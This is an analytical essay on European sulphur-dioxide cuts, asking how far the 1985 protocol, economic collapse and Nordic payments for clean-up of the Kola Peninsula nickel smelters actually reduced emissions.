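Between 1980 and 1990, emissions fell by 12 per cent in the member countries and by 11 per cent in Poland and Romania, which were not members. From 1985, when governments signed the protocol, they fell by 4 per cent in the member countries and 17 per cent in the two non-members. Some of the Polish fall probably came from the recession, which had begun by 1990. The members still had three years left to reach a 30 per cent cut, but only Hungary had passed that level by 1990. In Ukraine and Belarus, emissions were higher in 1990 than in 1980.

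The steep fall came in the next decade, when emissions dropped by 64 per cent in the member countries and 51 per cent in the other two. By 1995 Poland's emissions were 42 per cent below their 1980 level, well past the target it had declined to accept. Emissions in Bulgaria, which had accepted the target, were 28 per cent below.

Sulphur emissions have kept falling in the Eastern countries that later joined the European Union, though the latest total also includes Western member states. The European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990-2024* (2026) reports that sulphur oxide emissions across the 27 member states fell by 86 per cent between 2005 and 2024. The EU's target under the Gothenburg Protocol was a 59 per cent cut by 2020.

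### What brought the emissions down?

Vestreng and colleagues think the recession had the largest effect in the East in the early 1990s. Sulphur emissions fell because factories closed or cut production and power stations burned less coal. From about 1995, output stabilised in many of these countries and then slowly grew, but emissions kept falling because power stations were installing desulphurisation equipment and switching from coal and oil to gas.

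This gives a rough way to divide the fall, with the early part due mainly to recession and the later part mainly to cleaner technology. Leaving out Germany, emissions in the countries in the table dropped by 12.9 million tonnes between 1990 and 2000, and 8.4 million tonnes of that drop, or 65 per cent, came by 1995. The division is imprecise because some plants were already changing fuel in the early years and some economies were still shrinking in the later ones. But the differences between countries fit it. Russia had made 78 per cent of its cut for the decade by 1995, while Poland and the Czech Republic had made only about half of theirs.

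The Russian figure is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the series consists of RAINS estimates based on fuel use. A fall in energy use automatically lowers these estimates, whether or not anyone measured less sulphur.

The figures can also be used to check the Soviet gas plans, which Sokolovsky said would cut emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Emissions from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova and the Baltic states together fell 9 per cent, from 12.9 million tonnes in 1980 to 11.7 million in 1990. The plans would have had to deliver nearly four-fifths of the cut in the last three years. Either they were far behind schedule or Sokolovsky recalled them as more ambitious than they were. The Soviet Union could still have met its obligation by cutting the flux across its western border, which these totals do not show.

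Eastern Germany is a separate case because no other Eastern country had a rich neighbour that took over its power stations. Until 1990 East Germany had no specific rules for sulphur from lignite, and apart from a few very small trial installations, only one power station, in Berlin, had begun to use advanced controls. After reunification, operators closed or replaced old plants, fitted desulphurisation equipment to the large power stations and switched many smaller users to oil and gas. German emissions fell by 68 per cent in five years. Most of that fall must have come from the East, which had released 5.2 million tonnes in 1989, nearly as much as all of Germany released in 1990. West Germany had ratified the 1985 protocol and East Germany had not, but West Germany had also been tightening its own pollution law since 1974 and had the money to apply that law in the East.

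The other countries of Central Europe had the prospect of EU membership. The accession treaty set sulphur targets for 2010, which must have encouraged some governments to install filters earlier. The effect is hard to see in the totals, though. Emissions fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2000 in the six future members in the table, and by 63 per cent in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which were not preparing to join. The second group had the deeper recession, so the similar falls may have had different causes.

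The effects of EU law and the Convention are also difficult to separate. In 2016 the EU wrote its Gothenburg commitments for 2020 into a directive and added stricter ones for 2030. Twenty-five member states already meet the 2030 commitments for sulphur dioxide, according to the European Environment Agency's *Most EU Member States on track to meet key air pollutant emission reduction commitments*. A Polish power station that installs a filter today is obeying EU law, but that law is partly based on commitments made under the Convention.

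### How the Czech fall divides up

Czech emissions fell from 1,876,000 tonnes in 1990 to 264,000 in 2000, or by 86 per cent. Heijman, Krčílková and Jandová attribute the Czech fall in air pollution in the 1990s to technical change and changes in the structure of the economy. To say how much each contributed takes a method called decomposition. Ščasný, Ang and Rečka (2019), in *Decomposition Analysis of Air Pollutants During the Transition and Post-Transition Periods*, apply it to large Czech plants, using records of the pollution from each fuel at each plant. For every industry and fuel, they write emissions as a product of five factors:

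emissions = *Q* × *S* × *J* × *M* × *I*

*Q* is the output of the whole economy and *S* is the industry's share of it. *J* is the fuel the industry burns per unit of output, *M* is the share of that fuel that is of a given type, such as coal, and *I* is the pollution per tonne of that type. A recession lowers *Q*, the closure of heavy industry lowers *S*, a switch to gas lowers *M* for coal, and a filter lowers *I*.

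The difficulty is that the factors multiply. Suppose that one change halves Czech emissions and all the others together cut them by 72 per cent. If the halving comes first, it removes 938,000 tonnes. If it comes last, when there is less left to halve, it removes only 264,000. The method avoids this by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

effect of a factor = *L* × ln(new value ÷ old value)

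*L* is the change in emissions divided by the change in their natural logarithm, here about 822,000 tonnes. Halving a factor therefore accounts for a cut of about 570,000 tonnes (822,000 × 0.693), whatever order the changes happened in.

The published background figures are enough for a rough version. According to Ščasný and colleagues, the Czech economy took about a decade to recover its former size, so *Q* was roughly the same at the start and end of the period. The energy sector's share of the economy fell from 8 to 4 per cent. If all the sulphur came from that sector, as most of it did, the remaining factors together must have cut emissions by 72 per cent. The table divides this remainder using two invented figures, a fall of a fifth in fuel per unit of output and a fall of a fifth in coal's share of the fuel.

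| Factor | Change, 1990–2000 | Effect (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | None | 0 |
| Energy sector's share | Halved | −570 |
| Fuel per unit of output | −20% (invented) | −180 |
| Coal's share of fuel | −20% (invented) | −180 |
| Sulphur released per tonne of coal | −56% (what is left) | −680 |
| Total | −86% | −1,610 |

On these assumptions, filters and cleaner coal were the largest single cause, and the recession had no lasting effect because the economy recovered. The recession would explain more of the cut in the first five years, when output was well below its old level. The energy sector's share of the economy depends on prices as well as on how much electricity it produces, so 570,000 tonnes is only a rough estimate.

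Decomposition analysis shows how emissions fell, but not why anyone bought the filters. A Czech minister could have ordered them because of the protocol, the EU accession rules, or voters tired of the smoke, and emissions would have fallen by the same amount in each case.

### Would the members have cut anyway?

To isolate the treaty's effect, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what emissions would have been without it. Comparing members with non-members can mislead because governments choose whether to join, a problem statisticians call self-selection. A government that already expects its emissions to fall can promise a cut with little extra effort, so members may cut emissions more than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing.

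Nine of the eleven West European members of the 1985 protocol (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) had cut their emissions by more than 30 per cent by 1985, according to later figures from Vestreng and colleagues. France had cut its emissions by 53 per cent. On these figures, the nine governments had already made the cut that the protocol required when they signed it.

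An invented example shows how different methods deal with this. Country A joins a treaty in 1980 and countries B and C do not.

| Emissions | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (joins) | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| B (stays out) | 105 | 100 | 75 |
| C (stays out) | 125 | 100 | 67 |

Difference-in-differences estimates a treaty's effect by comparing the change in emissions in a country that joined with the change in one that did not. If emissions after 1980 fall by 40 in country A, which joined, and by 25 in country B, which did not, the treaty seems to have cut A's emissions by 15. This assumes that A's emissions would have fallen by the same amount as B's without the treaty. But if A had already cut 15 more than B in the 1970s and would have done so again anyway, the treaty had no effect.

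A synthetic control is a weighted average of non-members, chosen to match the member's past emissions. One quarter of B plus three quarters of C gives 120 in 1970 and 100 in 1980, the same as A. In 1990 the weighted average is 69, so the estimated effect is 9. Estimates from the same table are therefore 15, zero or 9, depending on the method, and the published studies disagree for much the same reason.

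### The statistical studies

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reviews most of the earlier work and adds the first estimates from synthetic controls. The main results for the 1985 protocol are:

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) | 25 European countries, 1980–90 | Model of how countries respond to each other's cuts | A success for sulphur |
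| Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) | 19 European countries, 1980–94 | Regressions comparing members and non-members | No discernible effect |
| Naughton (2010) | 16 European countries, 1980–2000 | Regression that allows for neighbours' emissions | No effect |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | Difference-in-differences with a separate trend for each country | No significant effect |
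| Isaksen | 12 Western members, 1970–94 | Synthetic controls | Emissions 22% lower after ten years |

The earliest evaluation, by Levy (1993), examines the diplomacy. In the title, Levy credits "tote-board diplomacy", named after the racecourse board that displays bets, because the Convention made public what each government had promised. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, list Levy among those who found that the protocol cut emissions further than expected. They also note later criticism that such studies ignored self-selection. Levy also wrote too early to see what happened after the collapse.

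The success that Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent found depends heavily on how they define a voluntary cut. *A Tale of Two Collectives*, an earlier draft by Murdoch and Sandler (1994), sets out the model using 26 countries. It counts all cuts made before the protocol as voluntary. After the protocol, it counts the first 30 per cent as required and only the rest as voluntary. This assumes that members made the first 30 per cent because of the protocol, which is the point in dispute.

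The draft is more useful on other questions. It finds that countries made smaller voluntary cuts when their neighbours cut more, as one would expect if they were partly relying on others to clean the air. Richer and politically freer countries cut more sulphur. If freedom itself led to larger cuts, the end of communist rule may have reduced emissions through elections and a freer press as well as through recession. But in the 1980s the free countries in Europe were mostly also the rich Western ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of freedom from that of wealth in the data.

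Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, accounted for countries' self-selection into the protocol. They found that members had cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Their sample was small and included only five years of data from before the signing, a short period for establishing each country's existing trend. The data also ended in 1994, so several of the last years fell in the Eastern recession.

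Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, had 25 years of earlier data. They gave every country its own curved trend and found no significant effect of either the 1985 protocol or the Oslo Protocol of 1994. But a finding of no significant effect may still leave room for a large one. The 2007 draft, which used simpler trends, estimated that the 1985 protocol cut emissions by 3.1 per cent a year. Over the eight years from 1986 to 1993, that would have left emissions about 22 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from 44 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Aakvik and Tjøtta also generated 1,000 sets of random placebo protocols to see how often chance alone would produce such a result. The answer depended on how they drew the placebos, and they concluded that the evidence was not definitive.

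Isaksen argues that the trends hide the treaty's effect. If a country's emissions fall faster after it joins, a trend line fitted to its whole record will bend to match the faster fall, leaving little to attribute to the treaty. When she added such trends to her own data, the effect disappeared.

Her synthetic controls draw on 51 countries, most often the United States, Iceland, New Zealand and Britain. In 1993 the twelve members' emissions were 49 per cent below the 1980 level, and those of their synthetic versions were 27 per cent below. She attributes the 22-percentage-point difference to the treaty. To test for chance, she pretended that each non-member had joined and calculated its "effect" too. No single member stands out clearly. France, for example, ranks fifth out of 42. But eleven of the twelve did better than their controls, and the average effect is very unlikely to be due to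 chance. The result weakens but does not vanish when she accounts for the members being neighbours.

The main problem with Isaksen's estimate is that it depends on the start date. She measures the effect from 1980, just after the Convention was signed, because governments may have acted before the protocol existed. With a start in 1987, when the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and insignificant. She suggests that governments had a reason to cut early if they knew that 1980 would be the base year. But the Nordic countries proposed that base year only in June 1983, and by 1982 the members were already 15 per cent below their controls, about two-thirds of the eventual gap, so those earlier cuts cannot have been a response to the proposal. The members may have been responding to the Convention, but it required no fixed cuts, and many of them were building nuclear or gas-fired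 power stations they had planned long before. A synthetic France made from countries without such a building programme would not have had the same fall in emissions. Isaksen acknowledges in a footnote that countries with falling emissions may have been more willing to join.

The evidence for the other protocols is a little more consistent. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2005) compared 23 European countries and found that members of the 1988 protocol cut nitrogen oxides by about 2.1 per cent a year more than non-members, and Naughton also found an effect. Isaksen estimates that members' nitrogen oxide emissions were 18 per cent below those of their controls after ten years, mostly because emissions rose in the controls and stayed level in the members. For the 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, she estimates a gap of 20 per cent. The Oslo Protocol looks weaker, because Finus and Tjøtta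 (2003) calculated that its sulphur targets were very close to what each country would have done in its own interest.

### Can any of these methods handle 1989–91?

Isaksen excludes the former Soviet republics, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Bulgaria, Romania and the whole of Germany, because an economic shock of that size would hide any effect of the treaty. This is sensible, but it means that the strongest evidence for the treaty comes entirely from Western countries, and applying her 22 per cent estimate to Ukraine would be a guess.

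Aakvik and Tjøtta include Eastern countries and make a single adjustment for all former communist countries from 1991 onwards. It lowers each country's emissions by the same amount, about 4 per cent a year. But Russian emissions halved between 1990 and 1995 while Romania's fell by a third, and some economies were growing again long before 2002. Any changes in emissions that the adjustment misses can be counted as effects of the treaty.

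The draft also treats the Czech Republic and Slovakia as non-members of the 1985 protocol from 1991 on, although Czechoslovakia had joined it and both successor states took over its membership in 1993. Their emissions were falling fast in those years, so counting them as non-members improves the non-members' record and makes the protocol look less effective.

A better statistical technique would not separate the treaty's effect from that of the economic collapse. Difference-in-differences needs non-members that went through the same upheaval, and the Eastern candidates are Poland and Romania. In the 1980s Polish emissions fell by 20 per cent and Romanian emissions rose by 24 per cent, so the result would depend largely on which country was used for comparison. A synthetic control would need several more such countries, with reliable figures going back well before 1980. Even the baseline figures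 for the East are uncertain.

The years between the signing and the collapse provide the best test of the protocol's effect, and in those years the Eastern members cut emissions less than the non-members did. This is fairly good evidence that the protocol had done little in the East by 1990. It does not rule out that governments would have acted before the deadline, or that the treaty later influenced what they built when they replaced their old plants.

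### If the treaty also changed non-members

All these comparisons assume that the treaty did not affect non-members. Suppose it cut members' emissions by 20 per cent and also led non-members to cut theirs by 10 per cent, because they copied the technology or did not want to be the exception. A comparison would find only about half of its effect on members.

Britain is a likely example. It refused to join the 1985 protocol but belonged to the Convention, and a 1988 European Community directive required it to cut emissions from large power stations. If the acid rain talks helped bring about that directive, they also lowered emissions in a country that Isaksen uses as a control. When she removed Britain and the other Convention countries outside the protocol, the average effect rose from 18 to 28 per cent. A second estimate, less sensitive to extreme cases, rose only from 17 to 19 per cent,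 so a few countries probably account for most of the change. Conversely, the treaty would look more effective than it was if members' polluting industries moved to non-members and raised emissions there.

Poland and Romania had both signed the Convention in 1979 and appeared in EMEP's tables of how much pollution each country sent to the others. Comparing them with neighbours that joined the 1985 protocol can at best show what the protocol added. It can't show whether years of shared measurement had already changed what officials in Warsaw or Moscow thought about sulphur. Testing that would require a communist country outside the Convention, and Albania was the only one in Europe. Its estimated emissions fell by 81 per cent between 1990 and 1995, from 74,000 tonnes to 14,000, and then more than doubled by 2000.

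## What did Nordic payments for Soviet clean-up achieve?

By 1990 the 1985 protocol had done little to cut Eastern sulphur emissions, and some of the largest sources were close to Finland and Norway, in the nickel towns of the Kola Peninsula in north-western Russia. The Nordic governments therefore tried paying for the clean-up. Norway kept its offer open for twenty years, but the smelter nearest its border never got the new equipment.

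### A price that suits both sides

A side payment is money or equipment that a country harmed by pollution gives the polluting country to get it to cut emissions. Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaner equipment for a smelter near a border costs £27 million a year, and that the cleaner air is worth £9 million a year to the smelter's own country and £36 million a year to the neighbour downwind.

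| £ million a year | Smelter's country | Neighbour | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment, no payment | −18 | +36 | +18 |
| Equipment, payment of 18 | 0 | +18 | +18 |
| Equipment, payment of 27 | +9 | +9 | +18 |
| Equipment, payment of 36 | +18 | 0 | +18 |

Without a payment, the smelter's country would lose £18 million a year, so it does nothing. Any payment between £18 million and £36 million leaves both countries better off. In symbols, the payment *T* must satisfy

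*C* − *D*₁ < *T* < *D*₂

where *C* is the cost of the equipment, *D*₁ the damage avoided in the smelter's country and *D*₂ the damage avoided next door. The size of the payment only decides who gets the joint gain of £18 million, so two governments can agree on the equipment and still haggle for years over the price.

The neighbour also has to guess the least the smelter's country would accept. If a new furnace would save £10 million a year in electricity, that country would settle for just over £8 million, but it has no reason to say so. If the savings came to £20 million, it would gain from the furnace without any help, and the payment would achieve nothing. If the neighbour pays in advance, it may lose its money and still get the smoke. It can wait until the furnace is finished, but then the smelter's country has to find the money first.

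Finland had good reason to consider such a bargain. *An analysis of SO2 negotiations between Finland and the Soviet Union* (Kaitala, Pohjola and Tahvonen, 1991) found that removing another tonne of sulphur cost much less on the Soviet side of the border. Efficient cooperation might therefore require Finnish money, mostly for drastic cuts in Kola and Estonia. A later study, *Economic reduction of acidifying deposition in Finland*, found that under the cheapest plan to protect southern Finland, about three-quarters of the spending would go to Estonia, Kola, Karelia and the St Petersburg region, and a quarter to Finland.

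### The acid rain game

The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler applied this reasoning to the whole of Europe in 1989, in a model he called the "acid rain game". Each country acting alone cuts its sulphur emissions until removing another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne does at home. If all the countries cooperate, they also count the harm abroad. Comparing the two outcomes shows which countries would gain from cooperation and which would lose. A downwind country such as Norway would gain, while an upwind one such as Britain can end up worse off unless the others compensate it.

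Mäler assumed that governments knew one another's costs and damage in full. The model in *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens, 1993) requires less information. In it, countries cut emissions gradually and need to know only the cost of removing the next tonne and the harm that tonne does. Payments between countries accompany the cuts, so that no country's total costs rise along the way and no group of countries would do better with a separate deal.

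They tried this on Finland, Estonia and the nearby parts of Russia, which they divided into seven areas:

| Area | Cut in emissions | Fall in deposition |
|---|---|---|
| Kola | 77% | 59% |
| Estonia | 44% | 18% |
| Northern Finland | none | 26% |
| Karelia | 3–13% | 10% |
| Three other areas | 3–13% | 6–7% |

Northern Finland makes no cuts because its sulphur does not reach the other areas. Cooperation saves the three countries a total of 688 million Finnish marks, but Estonia would lose without compensation. The scheme therefore has Finland pay 297 million marks in transfers.

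These results depend heavily on the values assigned to damage in the model, where a tonne of sulphur falling on northern Finland counts as about twenty times as harmful as a tonne falling on Kola. The 1991 study inferred such values from governments' past choices, assuming that a government that spends little on clean air does not value it highly. If the later figures have the same origin, they reflect what Moscow was willing to spend, which may have had little to do with what the smoke did to people living beside the smelters.

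A country can also receive less money if it reveals how much it values cleaner air. When Kaitala and colleagues doubled the value of pollution damage in Estonia in their model, total transfers fell to 286 million marks and Estonia received less. Estonia was still better off, because the cleaner air was now worth more to it. But a government that hid its concern could have received a larger payment for the same air quality.

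The economic optimum does not protect every forest either. Southern Finland would still receive 11.6 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year, more than the 10 kilograms that the forest soil in the earlier critical-load example could take. *The acid rain differential game* (1998) adds the soil's reserves of neutralising minerals to the model. In this version, deposition eventually falls to the critical load whether or not countries cooperate, but cooperation affects how much of the reserves is left by then.

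### Does payment reward the polluter?

Many people object to paying a polluter to stop. *Smokestack Diplomacy* (Darst, 2001) sets out the practical objection, drawing on more than 150 interviews with diplomats, officials, scientists and activists. Darst noticed that enthusiasm for East–West environmental cooperation peaked in the late 1980s, before the Cold War ended. In his view, Soviet leaders had used Western worries about pollution to appear cooperative, and their successors used the same worries to raise money.

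Darst describes several ways payments can backfire. A government that expects foreigners to pay has less reason to clean up by itself, a problem economists call moral hazard. A subsidy can also keep an old plant open when its owner would otherwise have closed it. In the worst case, a government threatens to do more harm unless others pay. Ukraine threatened to keep the Chernobyl reactors running until the West financed other sources of energy, and Russia threatened to go on dumping radioactive waste at sea until richer countries helped process it.

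Still, Darst thinks payments can work, and he found such blackmail rare because it requires many conditions at once. Sulphur is also poorly suited to blackmail, since the fumes reach the polluter's own people first. Darst advises donors to support what the recipient already wants, make recipients compete for the money, and avoid paying for cuts that have already happened or soon will. Refusing on principle would have left Norway with the pollution, and it had no better way to make the polluter pay because the Convention has no rule on liability.

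### Three nickel towns

Nikel lies a few kilometres from the Norwegian border and Zapolyarny a little further east. Together they made up the Pechenganikel combine, while Monchegorsk, further south, had its own combine. The Barents Observer's *PhD on the history of the Pechenga nickel plant* summarises the historian Lars Rowe's work on Pechenga, which belonged to Finland until 1944. Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted its nickel for their arms industries, and after the war the Pechenga combine became part of the Soviet arms industry.

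According to *El medio ambiente en la minería*, a collection on mining and the environment, the Kola nickel industry released about 570,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, more than Finland, Sweden and Norway combined. Finland released 240,000 tonnes. Miljødirektoratet, the Norwegian environment agency, puts emissions from Nikel and Zapolyarny alone at more than 400,000 tonnes a year in the 1970s and 1980s.

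Emissions later fell to around 100,000 tonnes, but Nordic money can hardly explain the fall. Pechenganikel had been smelting ore from Norilsk in Siberia, which contained much more sulphur than the local ore, and the end of those shipments was presumably the main reason. The Moscow Times (2020) dates the use of this ore to the late 1980s and early 1990s, somewhat later than Miljødirektoratet does, but both attribute the peak in emissions to it. In 2008 Pechenganikel still emitted 97,700 tonnes, five times Norway's national total.

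Norway knew from its own measurements, without relying on Soviet figures, that it had a problem. NILU has measured the air along the border since 1974 and has a station at Svanvik, 8 kilometres west of the Nikel smelter. That is close enough to trace the sulphur to the smelter without a source–receptor matrix.

### The offers of 1990

In a speech in Murmansk on 1 October 1987, Gorbachev invited the Nordic countries to cooperate on the northern environment. Brundtland, by then Norway's prime minister, welcomed the offer the next day. Nilsen (2022), reviewing Rowe's *Pollution and Atmosphere in Post-Soviet Russia*, recounts how pollution from Nikel became a central issue between the two governments. In 1990 and 1991, a campaign in the Norwegian border town of Kirkenes demanded an end to the "death clouds" from the Soviet Union. Bellona (2021), a Norwegian environmental group, writes that about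 40 per cent of northern Norway's residents were active in the campaign. A share that large must include people who did very little.

Gorbachev also made a promise to Finland, pledging tough action against the Kola smelters on a visit to Helsinki in October 1989. The Finnish prime minister, Harri Holkeri, visited the smelters the following spring and was angry to find the chimneys smoking as before. According to *Sierra*'s "No Friends to the Fir" (1991), Finland had offered to pay for technology from its state copper company, Outokumpu. Soviet officials preferred their own experimental process, which would take five to seven years, and the magazine blamed Soviet pride more than a lack of will. The officials gave way in September 1990.

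Sources disagree on how much the Nordic countries had offered. Sierra reports a $1 billion loan from Finland, Sweden and Norway. Elhuyar, a Basque science magazine, describes a $600 million grant from the same three governments for a plan by Outokumpu and the Norwegian company Elkem. The plan would have cut sulphur emissions by 95 per cent and been complete by 1995. Norway's own commitment was far smaller. The Barents Observer's *Norway withdraws money for Norilsk Nickel cleansing* states that Norway set aside 300 million kroner in 1990, or some tens of millions of dollars. The larger sums probably included loans for the whole project, and they may never have been firm commitments. The FCO's *Visits by Lord Caithness* (1990), a British diplomatic paper, mentions only a Norwegian initiative to pay for Western technology and gives no amount.

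### Why modernisation stalled

The Soviet Union broke up a year after its officials accepted the Finnish equipment. The rouble collapsed, and the smelters passed to Norilsk Nickel, which the Russian state privatised in the mid-1990s. Its main owner, Vladimir Potanin, was Russia's first deputy prime minister in 1996 and 1997, so the Nordic governments were negotiating with a government that included the polluter's main owner. The Russian environment ministry had very little influence over the smelter, and President Vladimir Putin abolished what was left of the ministry in spring 2000.

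Local people applied little pressure either. Almost everyone in Nikel depended on the combine for work, and the campaign against its fumes was on the Norwegian side of the border. Darst adds that people near such plants in north-western Russia worried mainly about dust and ash. Removing sulphur dioxide takes different, more expensive equipment, so much of the benefit of installing it would have gone abroad.

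Rowe concludes that Russian industrial aims and Norwegian environmental ones could not be reconciled. Nilsen, who edits The Barents Observer, thinks Rowe should have looked harder at the Norwegian environment ministry. In 1994 Norway moved its cooperation with Russia on nuclear safety from that ministry to the foreign ministry, and the cooperation became the most successful of the two countries' joint projects in the north. Nilsen's question is fair, but the comparison proves little about the ministry, because nuclear safety did not require a profitable private company to rebuild its plant.

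### What happened to Norway's grant

An agreement finally came in December 2001. According to the Nordic Investment Bank's *Environmental investment in the Kola Peninsula* (2001), Norway promised a grant of 270 million kroner, Sweden added $3 million, and the bank, which also managed the Norwegian money, lent $30 million. The project was to cost $93.5 million, less than a sixth of the smaller sum reported ten years earlier. Norilsk Nickel would contribute $35 million and had until 2010 to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, dust and heavy metals by 90 per cent from their 1999 level. Sulphur dioxide emissions were to fall from about 100,000 tonnes a year to about 12,000. That cut would have been more than four times Norway's total emissions, so Norway could not have matched it at home, however much it spent.

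Meanwhile the company became rich, making a net profit of $2.4 billion in 2005, according to The Barents Observer's *Norilsk-Nikel backs out from eco-deal*. The entire Norwegian grant was worth less than a week of that profit. In June 2008 the head of the company's Kola subsidiary said he did not need the money and the company intended to close the Nikel smelter and move production to Monchegorsk. The Norwegian government still kept the offer open. The Barents Observer's *Nickel-money still available* reports that the deputy environment minister, Heidi Sørensen, hoped Russia would keep its side of the agreement if Norway did.

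The agreement failed in November 2009, when Norilsk Nickel announced that it would not meet the terms and proposed new ones. The same month Norway's state investment fund excluded the company, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Exclusion of metallurgical and mining company* (2009) records, though for environmental damage in Siberia rather than on Kola.

Norway had paid out only about a sixth of the grant when the deadlines passed in 2010. It then asked for the money back, and the company returned all 46,678,000 kroner. The contract therefore protected Norway from the worst outcome in the two-country example, in which the victim pays and gets nothing. But the refund ended the company's obligations. Stortinget's *Innst. 162 S (2010–2011)*, a Norwegian parliamentary committee report, notes that only Russian rules could now force the company to cut its emissions. During President Dmitry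 Medvedev's visit in May 2010, Norway and Russia jointly declared that the emissions had to fall to a harmless level, but they set no figure.

The part of the project that did go ahead mostly moved sulphur emissions from one plant to another. At least 20.6 million kroner of the Norwegian money went to a new plant at Zapolyarny for pressing ore into briquettes. The old process burned off some of the sulphur, and the company expected the new one to cut Zapolyarny's emissions from 40,000 tonnes a year to 1,000. However, the sulphur stayed in the briquettes, which went to the smelter at Nikel, where there was no equipment to capture it. The Barents Observer's *SO2 emission from Nikel will increase* quotes the Norwegian environment ministry's admission that emissions at Nikel would rise by almost as much as they fell at Zapolyarny. The ministry explained that it had always treated the two plants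 as one project. Norway had therefore helped to pay for moving the sulphur closer to its own border, though it later got its money back.

### The closure of Nikel

Norilsk Nickel, by then known as Nornickel, shut the Nikel smelter on 23 December 2020. Potanin gave cleaner production as the main reason. Nickel is important for batteries, and Nilsen thinks the company wanted to sell to buyers who care how it makes the metal. He calls it a paradox that market forces finally stopped the fumes after two decades of diplomacy had failed. The smelter was also old, and the company had talked about closing it since 2008, so the wish for a greener reputation may have determined when it closed more than whether it closed.

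Air quality had already improved. *Luft- og nedbørkvalitet 2020* (Berglen, Nilsen and colleagues, 2021) found that sulphur dioxide on the Norwegian side stayed within Norway's critical levels throughout 2020, when the smelter was still running. *Nornickel shutters dirty copper smelter in push to go greener* reports that the company had reduced output at its older lines. In 2021, the first full year after the closure, pollution along the border fell to its lowest level in almost half a century of measurements, according to International Business Times' *Nornickel Smelter Closure In Russia Clears Air In Northern Norway*.

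In March 2021 the company also shut a metallurgical shop on its copper line at Monchegorsk. Nornickel's *Sulphur Project 2.0* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from its Kola plants have fallen by 85 per cent since 2015. If that is right, the company did not simply move the emissions from Nikel to Monchegorsk. Its claim to have eliminated all cross-border emissions is overstated, because the heating plant at Nikel still releases some sulphur dioxide in winter and outsiders know little about emissions from Zapolyarny. Bellona has called for full access to pollution data and for Russia to allow Norwegian monitoring stations back on its side of the border.

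Norway would probably have been better off if the smelter had been rebuilt, even though the rebuilt smelter might still be running today. Darst's worry about prolonging a polluter's life is therefore not supported in this case. Between 2010 and 2020 the old smelter and the Zapolyarny plant probably released at least 600,000 tonnes more sulphur dioxide than they would have done after the rebuilding. At 12,000 tonnes a year, the rebuilt plant would have needed fifty years to release that much.

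### Why the Baltic projects did better

The Soviet Union had made similar promises about the Baltic Sea. It belonged to a 1974 convention on protecting the sea, yet in 1991 a huge dam under construction near Leningrad was still causing large amounts of untreated sewage to enter the Gulf of Finland. JPRS's *Environmental Issues* (1990), an American digest of the foreign press, lists an August 1990 Finnish newspaper report of a commission's finding that the Baltic's pollution was getting worse. By the late 1990s, however, Darst considered the Baltic the most successful case of foreign payments for environmental protection in the former Soviet Union.

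Much of the money went into treating town sewage. People in St Petersburg or Tallinn had to live with their own dirty water, so the recipients wanted the clean-up too. After the Soviet Union broke up, regional authorities could also make more of the decisions themselves. A grant is also much more useful to a city that can't afford a treatment works than to a company with billions in profit.

The Baltic donors were also in a stronger position than Norway. Many towns of roughly similar importance discharged sewage into the Baltic, so a donor could fund another town if one asked for too much. Norway had no alternative to the one smelter 8 kilometres from Svanvik. The Baltic governments never pooled their funds, but they worked from a common list of sources and met regularly to discuss progress, so a stalled project was harder to overlook.

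The Estonian case shows how much the recipient's wider plans matter. Darst studied three plants in the north-west of the former Soviet Union that sent air pollution towards the Nordic countries. Attempts to modernise two of them failed, largely because the plants changed owners. A Western firm agreed to modernise the third, in Estonia, as part of buying it. Estonia hoped to join the European Union and had its own reasons to want the work done, so no subsidy was necessary.

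Cutting Polish air pollution was a less attractive investment for any single Nordic government. In 2000, only about one tonne in 27 of Poland's sulphur emissions fell on Sweden. If Sweden had paid for a filter on an average Polish power station, Poland itself, Germany and other neighbours would have received most of the benefit, so each had a reason to let Sweden pay.

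## Why did the cooperation survive the 1980s but lose its Moscow centre after 2022?

Nordic and Russian scientists kept working together while Norway and Russia argued over the smelter at Nikel. In *GAINS and EMEP modelling in the Russian Federation* (2019), Yaramenka, Morozova and colleagues studied air pollution at the regional level. Four of the eight authors worked for a Russian institute for air protection, and the others came from Sweden, Norway and Finland. EMEP's second modelling centre, MSC-East, was still in Moscow at the time. It had stayed in Moscow through the worst years of the 1980s but lost its place there after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

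### Three crises in five years

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six weeks after ministers signed the Convention. Relations between the blocs then got much worse, but work under the Convention continued:

| Crisis | What governments did next under the Convention |
|---|---|
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | The Soviet Union ratified in May 1980, Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus in June 1980, and Bulgaria in June 1981 |
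| Martial law in Poland, December 1981 | Seven European Community members ratified in July 1982, and the Executive Body first met in June 1983, under a Soviet chairman |
| New American missiles in Western Europe, from late 1983 | Both superpowers signed the financing protocol in September 1984, and 21 governments signed the sulphur protocol in July 1985 |

The Eastern ratifications (some are listed in Overheid.nl's *Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution*) may have been partly for show, since the treaty demanded so little. The Western ratifications are better evidence that governments wanted to continue cooperating. Belgium and six other Community members ratified only seven months after the Polish government imposed martial law, though they could easily have waited.

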